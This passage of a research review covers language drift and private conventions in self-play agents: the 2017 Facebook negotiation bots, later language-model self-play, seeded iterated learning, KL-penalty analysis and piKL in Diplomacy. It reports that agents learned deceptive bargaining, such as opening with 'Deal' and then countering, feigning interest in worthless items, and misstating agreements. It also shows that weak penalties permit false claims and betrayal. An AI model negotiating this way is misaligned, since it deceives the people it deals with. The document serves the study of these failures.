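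The agents also learned to begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and the other side rarely went on bargaining. The researchers suggest that the agents therefore predicted that such an opening would get their offer accepted. This habit resembles pragmatic drift, and it arose even with a frozen partner.

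Reinforcement learning moves an agent towards the best response to its training partner, including the partner's mistakes. If the partner is a frozen model trained to imitate people, the agent can profit from mistakes that people wouldn't make. Freezing the partner helped keep the agent's English readable, but it also meant the agent could exploit a partner that never changed.

The imitation policy was the most human-like of the four agents, but an optimised opponent still took advantage of it. In the same results, it scored about 5.5 points against a copy of itself but only 4.2 against an agent that had trained against it in 4,086 simulated conversations.

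### The shutdown story

Facebook disclosed the drift in its announcement of 14 June 2017, explaining that the agents had developed their own language for negotiating when both were updated, so the researchers had kept one of them fixed. A more alarming version spread at the end of July. Many articles put a shutdown in the headline, including The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

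Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, rejected this account in a statement printed by the fact-checking site Snopes: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped some experiments and then changed the training because it wanted bots that could talk with people. He compared stopping the experiments to stopping any other job on a computer. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and irresponsible, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*, and noted that research on agents that invent languages goes back decades.

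Facebook's account was also more favorable than the data. It said its best agent matched human negotiators and got better deals about as often as worse ones. It presented the longer, harder bargaining as an improvement and gave no agreement rates, so readers could not tell that this agent had failed to reach a deal in more than 40% of its games.

### The same game with a language model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the negotiation over books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. They let both sides learn, which had caused the drift in 2017, and their main experiments used no human games and no penalty for departing from human language.

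In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the dialogues that scored above average. They did this with three different rewards. In the mixed version, each player earned its own points, as in 2017. In the cooperative version, each earned the sum of both players' points, and in the strictly competitive version, each earned its own points minus the other's.

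They then paid workers to play against the models from the mixed and cooperative versions and collected 1,175 games. Perfect play would average 7.5 points in the mixed version and 15 in the cooperative one.

| Version and partner | Score before training | Highest score after | Deals before training | Deals after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Mixed, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
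| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement the model made by playing copies of itself carried over to games with people, which is unexpected given the 2017 results. But the model had started from a very low level. It often invented items, broke the format or entered a division that contradicted what it had just agreed, and self-play mainly taught it to complete the game. In the mixed version with people, scores rose in later rounds overall but not among games that ended in a deal (a correlation of −0.04), so the model had not become a better bargainer. It also did not become stubborn like the 2017 agents, perhaps because two stubborn copies would have scored zero and the researchers would have discarded their games.

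The cooperative version showed signs of overfitting. Its score with people peaked at 11.6 and then declined before the tenth round. By that round, people and the model reached a deal in only 64% of games, which implies an average of little more than 9.6 points even if every deal was perfect. Copies of the model still agreed 91% of the time. One reason for the lower rate with people was that the model's messages had become very long, and people sometimes didn't read them to the end. Copies have no difficulty with long messages, so self-play did little to keep them short.

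### A private convention for filling in the form

The strictly competitive version failed with every partner except copies of itself. Liao and colleagues found that the model had learned to enter the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose the players agree that the model will take three books and its partner will take two hats and a ball. The model enters two hats and a ball. A copy makes the same mistake and enters three books, so the two entries add up to the whole pool and the game accepts them. A human partner correctly enters two hats and a ball, so both players claim the same items, neither claims the books, and there is no deal.

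In preliminary tests with people, who did not share this convention, about 95% of games ended without a deal. The reversed entries show that the model was failing to complete deals rather than refusing them. The 95% figure alone would not prove bad play, because in a strictly competitive game a player can always secure the game's value of zero by refusing every offer.

Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of successful games. Few strictly competitive games ended in a valid deal, so the researchers widened the filter to include deals that scored zero. With so few training examples, an odd habit that happened to succeed could become dominant. In the other two versions, the correct format presumably succeeded often enough to become standard.

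They suggest several reasons why those versions did not drift severely. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit, better language models may be more robust, or a model that has learned from many people's writing may behave more like a varied population than a single partner. The number of games does not seem to be the main difference from 2017, since ten rounds of 500 come to 5,000 games and Lewis told Snopes that the 2017 agents drifted after thousands of conversations. But the 2017 network was tiny and had learned English only from the game's own dialogues, so it started with much less knowledge of ordinary usage.

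The researchers also tested the value of human games. After training on 300 of the 2017 dialogues, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people in the mixed version, nearly matching the result of ten rounds of self-play without them. Two further rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7. When the researchers started with games generated by GPT-4 instead, the score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds, then fell to 3.6 in the third, while the score with copies slipped only from 5.8 to 5.6. This is a single run, but here too the self-play score barely reflected a much worse result with people.

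### Did self-play make the model more honest?

Liao and colleagues contrast their findings on honesty with the 2017 findings. They had GPT-4 check each message for false statements about the player's values, impossible proposals and final entries that contradicted the agreement. The share of messages with at least one of these faults fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed version and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

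The two findings are compatible. The check counts confusion and lies together, so most of the early faults may have been confusion. It would also miss the 2017 feint, because an agent that asks for worthless books makes no false statement about their value, proposes nothing impossible and need not break an agreement. The 2017 paper reported examples of deception but did not measure a rate, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

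The later paper also raises a doubt about how people behaved in the 2017 experiments. Its workers earned 20 cents per point in the mixed version. The 2017 workers received a flat fee per game and a 5-cent bonus only for a perfect score, which encouraged them to finish quickly. If the same pay applied when they faced the bots, walking away from a stubborn partner usually cost them nothing. People with more money at stake might have put up with the repeated demands for longer.

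### Fixed partners in 2026

The 2017 problem has reappeared with much stronger models. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen-3.5 on the same game, some against a frozen partner and some in pairs where both sides learned. They then tested the agents with other language models in 1,000 new scenarios. The table shows how often the larger, 9-billion-parameter agents reached a deal.

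| Training | With the training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against frozen Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Against frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Both sides learning | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |

The agent that trained against frozen Qwen lost a third of its deals when it faced DeepSeek, which is clear evidence of overfitting. The evidence is weaker for the agent that trained against DeepSeek, since it did just as well with GLM and failed only with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues read that failure as a sign that its skill depended on its partner. But two hard bargainers can also fail to agree because neither gives way, and even the jointly trained agent reached far fewer deals with a copy of itself.

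Joint training, which had ruined the English of the 2017 agents, gave the best results here. These agents started with a far better command of language. They were also penalized slightly for moving away from their starting model and sometimes played against older versions of each other, both of which discourage private codes. A separately developed model would probably have trouble understanding such a code, so the 98.4% with DeepSeek suggests that the agents had not drifted far. The advantage again came from closing more deals rather than better ones. With DeepSeek, the jointly trained agent in the table earned slightly less per deal than the one trained against DeepSeek alone.

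All these test partners were language models, which may react to pressure differently from people. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on this game and five other tasks until it matched or exceeded the GPT-5 models' scores. They also found that leading models often reveal private information unprompted and abandon a contested position after little resistance. The same compliance made the 2017 imitation policy easy to exploit. An agent that bargains mainly with such models could again learn that repeating a demand works, and a high rate of agreement with them would not show whether people would walk away.

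## Keeping language human during training

Facebook's researchers kept their bots' English readable by freezing one agent in each pair and training on human dialogues at intervals. Both measures hold something in place while the reward changes everything else. Later methods do the same with a reference policy, the sentences an agent can choose from, or the other tasks a listener has to perform. Their designers wanted agents that people could understand. None of the experiments in this section involves an adversary, so they are evidence only about how well an agent copes with ordinary counterparts.

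### Human examples before and during self-play

Researchers with few human examples can let the agents invent a language and then use the examples to teach them English, or teach English first. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared these orders in two games. In the first, a speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener had to reconstruct it. The target language was artificial, with one word for each value. In the second, the listener had to use a description to pick one photograph out of ten, and the target language was the English of human captions. The researchers then tested the listener on new cases described in the target language.

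Teaching the language first worked best, and it was better to use every example before self-play than to hold some back. To see why, suppose self-play comes first in the game with the cup, key and ball, and the listener learns that "key" means the cup, "ball" means the key and "cup" means the ball. A human example then teaches it that "cup" means the cup, so two words now mean the cup and none means the ball. If the example comes first, self-play has to assign the other two words to the key and the ball, because a code that leaves an object without a word loses reward. Only two of the six codes remain, and a second example would leave only the English one. Lowe and colleagues saw both patterns in a small version of their first game.

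Supervision only at the start of training is not enough, though. In the photograph game, listeners that received all their supervision before self-play did much worse than listeners that alternated between the two. Each burst of self-play usually lowered the listener's accuracy on English captions, but the next round of supervision more than made up the loss. The researchers interpret the alternation as a search for a language that both agrees with the human examples and succeeds in the game.

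Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, but the alternating schedules differed little from one another. Training 50 pairs of agents from different random starts and then training a single agent to imitate them helped more. Conventions that all 50 pairs share probably come from the human examples, while those specific to one pair tend to cancel out. These results are for a listener with a 100-word vocabulary, and the researchers did not test whether people could understand the speakers.

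### Teachers and students

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, preserved English without going back to the human examples. They borrowed an idea from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who hears a limited number of sentences picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so irregularities tend to disappear. The method starts with a speaker and a listener that have already learned from human data. These are the students, and training repeats the following cycle:

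1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together for reward, for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker describe many situations, always using its likeliest message.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener, for reward, to understand it.

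The student should learn what made the teacher successful but miss many of its quirks, because the student's training stops before it has memorised them. The teacher's training in step 2 can be too short or too long. In a toy game with 3,125 objects, imitation kept interrupting progress when the teacher trained only briefly, and when it trained for a long time, its language had already drifted before the students imitated it.

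The main test was the earlier game with two translators, from French to English and from English to German. Before joint training, the first program's English scored 29.4 BLEU and the pair's German scored 15.7. The table shows the changes after joint training, averaged over five runs. In the last three rows, the researchers trained both programs to earn reward and to match the original human translations at the same time, with different weights on the human data.

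| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| First program frozen | +5.3 | unchanged |
| Both trained for reward alone | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about unchanged |
| Reward and human data, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | fell |
| Reward and human data, weight 1 | +11.7 | drift stopped |
| Reward and human data, weight 5 | +9.0 | drift stopped |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German without a loss of English, but its advantage over human data at a well-chosen weight was less than one point. There is some evidence that, as proposed, imitation removed some of the oddities. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training, the English quickly deteriorated each time while the German kept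 improving. The cycle suppresses drift only while it is running, because the reward still favours drift.

Meaning benefited less than grammar. The English messages became more fluent, but a separate program that used them to pick the right photograph stayed about as accurate as before, and rare words still drifted.

A second paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), compared the methods over longer runs. Training on reward and human data together kept the English stable for about 150,000 steps before it suddenly collapsed. A heavier weight on the human data only delayed the collapse. Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker gave real human translations a much lower probability, presumably because it was never trained on human text again. The combined method adds the human data to the teachers' training,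 while the students still imitate the teachers. It avoided the collapse and ended with the best English score and a similar German score.

The collapse may have come from a mismatch between the human translations, which were of recorded talks, and the game, which used image captions. By the time the English collapsed, the changes to the network that would improve play had begun to conflict with those that would fit the talks. Lu and colleagues favour this explanation but say the exact mechanism is unclear. If they are right, human data from a different kind of conversation can protect an agent's language for a while and later destabilise it.

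### What a KL penalty permits

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises its expected reward minus λ · D(π‖τ), where τ is the fixed anchor policy. If r(a) is the reward for message a, the best possible policy is

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ) over all messages and makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(a) = λ · ln( π\*(a)/τ(a) ) + λ · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for any policy π into

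λ · ln Z − λ · D(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

If one message earns Δ more reward than each of the others, the penalised optimum multiplies its odds under the anchor by exp(Δ/λ). When Δ = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, at λ = 0.1, and exp(10), or about 22,000, at λ = 0.02. The table applies these multipliers to a garbled phrase that the training partner happens to reward and to a false claim in ordinary English.

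| Message | Anchor | Optimum at λ = 0.1 | Optimum at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled phrase | 1% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| Fluent false claim | 40% | 83.1% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent rarely uses the garbled phrase but makes the false claim more than four times in five. To make the false claim no more than half the time, the agent would need a λ of about 0.5, where the garbled phrase would hardly rise above its original 1%. A penalty tuned until the language looks normal can therefore be far too weak to prevent dishonesty.

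The penalty depends on how common a message is, not on whether it is true. If people told this lie only once in a hundred times, the penalty would discourage it as much as the garbled phrase. An anchor trained on mostly honest negotiators therefore gives some protection against unusual lies, but little against the feint in the Facebook example, because asking for books is an ordinary request. A general language model used as the anchor also cannot give "the hat is worthless to me" a low probability for being false unless its input includes what the hat is worth to the speaker.

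The penalty also works better against longer stretches of garbled text, because the probabilities of successive words multiply. A garbled sentence of ten words, each with a probability of 1% given the words before it, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the anchor. At λ = 0.1, it would need a reward advantage of 4.6 to make up half of the agent's messages. One such word in an otherwise normal sentence would need an advantage of only 0.46. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than at stopping one word from taking on the meaning of another.

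### Choosing among sentences from a frozen model

Lazaridou and colleagues tried a stricter constraint in their game with two cartoon scenes. They froze the network that had learned to write captions and trained a second network to choose among 20 of its captions. The caption writer saw only the target scene, so its captions often fitted both scenes. The chooser saw both scenes and learned from whether the listener succeeded.

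The researchers built two kinds of chooser. One scored each caption by how well its words suited the pair of scenes, with or without a bonus for captions to which the frozen writer assigned a high probability. The other estimated how likely a listener would be to pick the target after reading the caption, and multiplied this by the caption's probability. The table shows success on difficult pairs of scenes. For the results with people, the researchers collected 400 judgments per speaker.

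| Speaker | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen caption writer, likeliest caption | 77% | 78% |
| Writer tuned on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Writer tuned on reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Writer tuned on reward and captions, light weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Writer tuned on reward and captions, equal weights | 90% | 69% |
| Chooser, direct score | 92% | 81% |
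| Chooser, direct score and caption probability | 91% | 78% |
| Chooser with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

Every speaker whose caption writer had changed did worse with people than the original writer. All the choosers did at least as well as the original, but only the one with a model of the listener was clearly better. That chooser came close to the 87% reached by a program that picked the most distinctive of the captions people had written for the scene. The speaker that did best with people scored lower with its training partner than several that people understood badly, so success with the partner was a poor guide to success with people.

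Choosing among sentences drawn from a frozen model also limits divergence without a penalty. The agent can send only one of the 20 sentences drawn, so its probability of sending any given sentence is at most 20 times the probability of getting that sentence in a single draw. Its divergence from the distribution it samples from therefore can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats, however large the reward.

Words can still change their meaning under this limit. The speaker that wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground was one of these choosers. Captioning models sometimes make mistakes, and a chooser can learn to pick a mistaken caption that helps its partner. In the printed examples, the version that also took the caption's probability into account described the same scene correctly, but it did no better with people overall.

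A chooser can also pick only from the captions the frozen model proposes. If one caption in a hundred would distinguish the scenes, a draw of 20 includes one only 18% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that the method would do poorly with a general language model whose sentences don't fit the situation.

### Separating the intent from the wording

Another approach trains the agent's decisions but not its phrasing. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018) applies it to bargaining over goods from Craigslist classified ads, using 6,682 human dialogues. The system reduces a message such as "How about 150?" to a coarse act, propose(price=150). It learns a strategy for choosing these acts and retrieves wording to express them, so reward does not have to shape individual words.

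Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had a program learn the acts itself, in the game with books, hats and balls. For each possible pool of items, it sorted human messages into 50 intents by their effect on the replies and the eventual deal, not by their wording. "i want the hat" therefore fell into the same group as a longer message that asked for the hat and offered everything else. One network then learned to choose an intent and another to put it into words, and reinforcement learning changed only the network that chose the intent.

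The researchers collected 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, some between an agent and a person and others between two people. They compared agents that chose intents with agents that wrote word by word. The human partners rated each agent's language from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Points | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
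| Word by word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Intents, imitation | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Intents, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Intents, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| People | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The intent-based agents scored higher on both measures under every kind of training. But reinforcement learning lowered their language rating by 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the word-by-word agents. The ratings therefore provide no evidence that separating intent from wording reduced the damage from reinforcement learning. Both drops are small, and the results come without margins of error.

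Other measures favour the separation more clearly. Training all of a network's parameters for reward alone produced high scores but a poor fit to human dialogue, whereas training only the choice of intent raised the score and kept the fit. The agent that trained only its choice of intent also repeated a message in just 1% of its dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained like the 2017 bots, with both reward and human dialogues shaping the whole network.

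Misleading behaviour survived because it comes from the agent's strategy, not its wording. Some agents still pretended to restate an agreement while changing its terms, as the 2017 bots had done. Yarats and Lewis found this only in agents that planned with rollouts. In principle, meanings can also drift while the wording stays frozen, because freezing fixes how each intent is worded, but the agent may not choose that intent in the situations where a person would. For example, an agent that sees a key could choose the intent that produces the word "cup", and a partner that is also learning could come to interpret "cup" as "key".

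### One listener for several tasks

People use the same words in many conversations, which partly protects those words from drift, since a private meaning that helps in one conversation causes trouble in others. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas tried to reproduce this effect by having one listener work with several speakers that had different goals.

Their two-button game shows how this works. In the original version, the speaker needs the listener to push red when it sees the triangle. A listener that understands English 70% of the time unlearns it if the speaker says "push red" for the triangle only 20% of the time. The modified version adds a second speaker with the opposite goal, which needs blue for the triangle. This speaker also starts by saying "push red" for the triangle 20% of the time, which is mostly wrong for the first speaker's goal but mostly right for its own. At the start, the two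 speakers' effects on the listener cancel out. But because the listener mostly understands English, both speakers are rewarded for using the English message for the button they need. As they begin to change, both also move the listener towards English.

In this game, the listener provably never drifts if it starts above 50% and the two speakers start alike. The proof assumes exactly opposite goals and very simple agents, so it explains the mechanism but may not hold for larger systems.

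The researchers tested the idea in a strategy game where an instructor gives orders in English and an executor controls the army. They created several versions of the game by changing the strengths of the units. One executor trained on three versions, with a separate instructor for each, and others trained only on the original. To check whether the executors still understood ordinary orders, the researchers paired them with instructors the executors had not trained with. The table shows how often these pairs won.

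| Unfamiliar instructor | Executor trained on one version | Same, with three times the games | Executor trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates human instructors | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained on version D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on version E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained on version F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

Most of the shared executor's apparent advantage came from playing more games. Its advantage over the first executor is 12 to 15 points, but it had three times as much practice because it played the same number of games on each of its three versions. Compared with an executor that had equal practice, its advantage is between 1.5 and 4.2 points.

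The shared executor also drifted less on a more direct measure. The researchers ordered the executors to build particular units and recorded what they built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over the types of unit ordered, came to 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the shared one. A common error was building spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game, so the mistake helped the pair win. Changing the units' strengths makes the same misunderstanding less likely to help in every version.

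### Language models that play against earlier versions

Self-play can also be a method of imitation. In self-play fine-tuning, a language model answers prompts from a dataset that already contains good answers. Its next version learns to make the dataset's answers more likely and its predecessor's answers less likely, and the process repeats. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse this as a game between two players. One looks for a reward that separates the dataset's answers from the model's. The other is the model, which maximises that reward minus a KL penalty for leaving its previous version. The best next version is

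πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) · exp( rₖ(y)/β ),

where y is an answer, rₖ is the current reward and β plays the part of λ. This is the same optimum as before, with the previous version as the anchor. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward as β · ln( πₖ₊₁(y)/πₖ(y) ) plus a constant, so the method needs no separate reward model.

An anchor that moves after every round doesn't limit the total change. With a constant advantage of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of the garbled phrase rises from 1% to 6.9% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. After five rounds it reaches 99.6%, the same probability that a single round with a fixed anchor and a weight of 0.02 would produce.

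Self-play fine-tuning guards against this runaway change because its reward varies during training. If the model starts to overuse a phrase that is rare in the dataset, that phrase helps distinguish the model's answers from the dataset's and loses reward. The reward in a negotiation or strategy game has no such correction, so it matters there that the anchor stays fixed. Seeded iterated learning also lacks a fixed reference after its first round, which may be another reason its speaker fitted human translations poorly.

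Li and colleagues prove only that the average of all versions approaches an equilibrium, provided that the model can match the dataset, whereas developers normally use the last version. In experiments on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, their variant, which keeps the reward bounded, usually did better than earlier methods. For the smallest model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, rose from 67.6% to 71.9% in three rounds, compared with 69.7% for ordinary supervised training. Such tests measure general ability and would not detect a private code, and the method gives the model no conversational partner with whom to develop one.

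### Testing whether people still understand

A low KL divergence does not prove that an agent's words have kept their meanings, partly because the figure is normally an average over many situations. Suppose a certain word is needed in one situation out of a hundred, and the agent always replaces it with a word that the anchor would use there only once in a thousand times. The divergence in that situation is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but this complete change in a word's meaning adds only 0.07 nats to the average.

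The penalty also usually applies only to what an agent writes, so it does not directly stop an agent from misreading normal English, as the executor did when it built spearmen instead of swordsmen.

The direct test of language drift is to show the agent's messages to people who have never worked with it and compare their success with the training partner's. The same people should receive messages for the same situations from the anchor policy and from human writers, which shows how difficult the task is without drift. Having the agent act on messages written by people tests its understanding.

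The situations have to be hard enough for the exact meaning to matter, because a vague or slightly wrong message may go unnoticed in an easy one. In a study by Lazaridou and colleagues, people given a random human caption picked the right scene 92% of the time in easy pairs but 81% in difficult ones. The listeners must also have little chance to learn the agent's habits, so the researchers mixed messages from several similar speakers in each session.

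Between such tests, an artificial listener trained only on human captions can be a cheap substitute for people. In the same study, its choices were a statistically significant predictor of people's success. Separately developed language models can serve a similar purpose, as they did for the negotiating agents of 2026, but they may share tendencies that people lack.

Even a good test with people can miss rare changes. With 400 judgments, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A word needed in one situation in a hundred would come up only about four times, so researchers would have to add situations that call for rare words.

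## Anchoring the choice of moves: the piKL algorithm

Keeping an agent's language human does not prevent private conventions in its moves, like those of the Hanabi agents. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in Diplomacy without messages. Their main remedy, an algorithm called piKL, applies a KL penalty to the agent's moves while it plans them.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one unit for each centre, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal only through their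 moves.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, the surviving players share the win in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

Players need one another because a single unit can't dislodge another of equal strength. An attacker needs support, often from another player's unit, and the support counts only if it names the exact move the attacker makes. Suppose a French army in Burgundy and an Italian army in Tyrolia both border a German army in Munich. They can dislodge it if France attacks and Italy supports, or the other way round. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nothing happens. Either arrangement works, but only if both players choose the same one.

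### DORA's private conventions

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, each a complete set of orders for the player's units. DORA therefore uses one neural network to propose promising actions and another to estimate how well each player will score from a position. On each turn, it computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions, looking one turn ahead. It also tries small changes to its best actions and adds the better ones to the set. Both networks then learn from the result.

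This worked very well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% over 26 games with top human players (78% after an adjustment for luck), even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA was still exploitable. A program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of it won about 90% of their games.

With seven players, DORA's results depended on which agents it played with. The researchers put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another. DipNet is an imitation policy. SearchBot uses networks trained on human games and computes an equilibrium among the moves they propose. DNVI-NPU was trained much like DORA, but started from human games.

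| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six DNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| DNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored below an even share of 14.3% against SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse against DORAs. DORA and DNVI-NPU each did badly when playing alone against copies of the other. A difference in skill can't explain this, because the stronger agent should have done well in at least one of the two line-ups.

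The comparison between two separate training runs of DORA is even clearer. Although the same method produced both agents, one scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% with the roles reversed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably settles on different, incompatible equilibria in different runs. They did not identify the conventions themselves, so the evidence for those conventions is indirect.

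### Starting from human games is not enough

Starting self-play from a human-trained network made DNVI-NPU much better than DORA against human-like opponents. But to get DNVI-NPU's best results, the researchers also had to keep using the original network to propose actions during self-play and stop training early.

Even then, DNVI-NPU did not play much like a person. Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent's most likely order for a unit matched the order a human had given. DNVI-NPU matched 37.8% of the time and DORA 29.1%. Jacob and colleagues consider both results poor, although a random guess would match only about 4% of the time, since a unit has 26 legal orders on average.

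In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked this change during training, including in DNVI, a version that starts from human games and then updates both of its networks freely. Like DORA, DNVI moved away from human play as training progressed, as measured on about 630 held-out human games. Starting from human games determines only the agent's initial conventions. The reward does nothing to preserve them afterwards, just as the translators' reward did nothing to preserve English.

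### How piKL chooses a move

Jacob and colleagues keep the human data in use every time the agent plans a turn. In their algorithm, each player i tries to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy for the current turn, π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other six players, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The anchor τᵢ is an imitation policy's prediction of what a person would do in that player's position.

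This is the same penalised objective as before, except that the reward now depends on what six other players are choosing at the same time. The agent therefore has to work out all seven policies together. It does so with a modified form of hedge, the algorithm that gives more probability to actions that have done well so far:

1. Sample up to 30 likely actions for each player from a network trained on human games.
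2. Draw one action for each player from that player's current policy.
3. For each of a player's candidate actions, estimate the score it would have brought against the actions just drawn for the others.
4. Update Q(a), the average of these scores for action a over all rounds so far, and compute the player's new policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then average each player's policies over all rounds. The agent draws its real action from its own average.

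The new policy in step 4 is

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The temperature κ starts high and shrinks towards zero, which stops the policies from reacting too strongly to the first few draws. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary hedge, and with a very large λ it returns the anchor. Once κ is negligible, it becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the optimum derived earlier for a fixed reward.

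The agent plays the average because the policies in individual rounds can keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, and any one of them may be easy to counter.

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over all rounds with the best single policy in hindsight. Under piKL, regret in the penalised objective grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the regret per round approaches zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies therefore converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the penalty also makes the latest policies converge in such games, so averaging isn't necessary there. Neither equilibrium result covers seven players, so the evidence for piKL in Diplomacy is experimental.

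### One choice at different anchor strengths

Suppose an agent has three possible actions on a turn: the usual move, a betrayal that people rarely choose, and another ordinary move. To keep the calculation simple, assume the estimated scores have settled and κ is negligible.

| | Usual move | Betrayal | Other move | Average estimated score | Divergence from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score Q | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 | | |
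| Anchor (λ = ∞) | 80% | 2% | 18% | 0.298 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 81.3% | 3.7% | 15.0% | 0.299 | 0.009 nats |
| λ = 0.01 | 9.0% | 90.7% | 0.3% | 0.354 | 3.25 nats |
| λ = 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.360 | 3.91 nats |

At λ = 0.1, the calculation multiplies each move's anchor probability by exp(Q/0.1) and divides by the total. The betrayal's Q is 0.06 higher than the usual move's, which multiplies its relative odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. At λ = 0.01, the multiplier is exp(6), or about 403, which outweighs people's 40-to-1 preference for the usual move. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.016.

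A strong anchor also limits how much the agent loses when its estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent has underestimated how its victim will retaliate, and the betrayal is worth only 0.28. At λ = 0.01, the agent still betrays 90.7% of the time and loses about 0.018 compared with always making the usual move. At λ = 0.1, it loses less than 0.004. But if the estimate was right, the agent at λ = 0.1 gives up nearly all of the available gain. The best anchor strength therefore depends partly on how reliable the estimates are.

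As with false claims, the penalty depends only on how common the move is, so it would encourage betrayal in a position where most people would betray their ally.

### How far the agent can move from the anchor

The first theorem in Jacob and colleagues' paper limits the distance between the average policy π̄ and the anchor:

D(π̄‖τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + B),

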